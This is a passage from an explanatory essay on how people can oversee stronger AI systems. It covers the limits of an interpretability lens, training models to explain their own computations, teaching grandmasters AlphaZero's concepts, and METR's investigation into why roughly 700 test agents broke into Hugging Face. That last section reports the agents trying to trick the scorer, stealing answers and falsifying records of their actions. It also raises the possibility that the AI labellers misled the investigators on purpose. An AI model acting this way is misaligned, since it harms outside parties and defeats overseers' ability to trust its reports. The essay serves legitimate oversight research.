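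A list of words still leaves much to interpret. A reader can't tell from "trick" who is tricking whom, and "fake" might refer to the whole situation or to one document in it. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and, its creators say, captures the underlying structure incompletely. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that outsiders can use the method but doesn't test the larger claims.

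The lens is designed to find what a model could readily put into words, but most of the model's processing lies elsewhere. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the activity the lens identifies, Claude lost more complex abilities but still interacted normally, with fluent speech, correct grammar and recall of simple facts. The lens could therefore miss anything that influences an answer through this remaining, automatic processing, such as a habit of preferring one kind of essay.

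### Training models to explain themselves

Since models do not explain their computations reliably by default, researchers have tried to train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers for training. In one task, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict this. In another, the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the copy had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced part of the model's activity with activity from the same sentence about Rome.

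They compared the copy with a different model that had received the same training, and with the original model without any training. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Prediction about Qwen3-8B | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
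| Effect of replacing activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that the hint would change its answer, although the hint did change it in about half of them. A modest amount of training therefore made a large difference. The copy did better than the other model, which suggests that a model's own internals help it explain itself.

This advantage may come more from the explainer's similarity to the model it explains than from introspection. In a third task, models described what kinds of input activate particular features of Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B, whose internals are less similar, scored 70.3. If a new model isn't trusted to report on itself, a developer might therefore be able to use an older, trusted relative as the explainer.

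In all three tasks, people first choose what to ask about. The explainer can indicate whether a given hint changed the answer, but it doesn't list every influence unprompted. Its training also relies on experiments researchers already know how to run, so the training data would omit any reason those experiments miss. The main gain is speed, because an overseer could ask about thousands of possible influences and run the full experiment on a few to check. Li and colleagues recommend more rigorous checks when the stakes are high.

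### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A correct explanation of a stronger system is useful to a human overseer only if people can learn from it. Chess is a good test of this because AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without human supervision. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) tried to teach some of AlphaZero's concepts to four top grandmasters.

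Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of chess play it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that were unusual in human play and that another network could learn from examples. They then collected positions that illustrated each of these concepts. Four grandmasters first solved some of the positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

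This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but the study had only four participants. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Practice with unfamiliar positions could also explain part of the improvement. And because the researchers discarded concepts that a network could not learn from examples, the study provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

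The grandmasters also may not have learned AlphaZero's reasons. They learned to choose its moves more often, which they might do by recognising a type of position without being able to say what makes the move good. Dominance depends on stated beliefs, so an overseer with this skill would have to use it to state a judgment, such as how good a particular move is. That could be enough to reward a chess program correctly, but it wouldn't reveal any reason for the program's choice that the examples did not illustrate.

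### Inferring why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

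The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and that stealing the answers was a lesser goal. For part of the evidence, the investigators had AI systems label every motive expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Expressed motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
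| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels cannot show which motive was the main one, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have received both of the most common labels. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, which gave the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. METR believed these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and its staff had no time to check the labels carefully.

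Another problem is that the AI systems that assigned the labels ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that these systems often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could not rule out that they had been misleading on purpose. An overseer that combines people and AI systems has this weakness whenever the people can't check the AI systems' work themselves.

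The agents' actions support the conclusion independently of the labels. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they kept looking for ways to trick the scorer because they believed it would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. One leading agent seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no link between Hugging Face and the programs used in the test, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

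METR could not apply the standard test of faithfulness, which would have meant telling new agents that the scorer checked only the answer and seeing whether they still joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, which OpenAI had shut down and restricted access to. METR therefore had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did on one occasion.

There was some reason to believe what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. They openly discussed cheating, and while many tried to falsify the record of their actions, they showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, but this is harder to interpret because agents could have had that motive without mentioning it. If one in ten of the 1,300 agents had this motive, and those 130 mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, as Claude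 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, there would be about 32 mentions. At the 2 per cent rate from the experiments with flawed scoring, there would be two or three.

The evidence is therefore strong that almost all of these agents were interested in the scorer, but weaker that this interest was their main motive. METR's investigation did not cover the training that produced the behaviour, so it does not explain how the agents acquired that interest. An overseer who had to match the whole training run would need to know that too.
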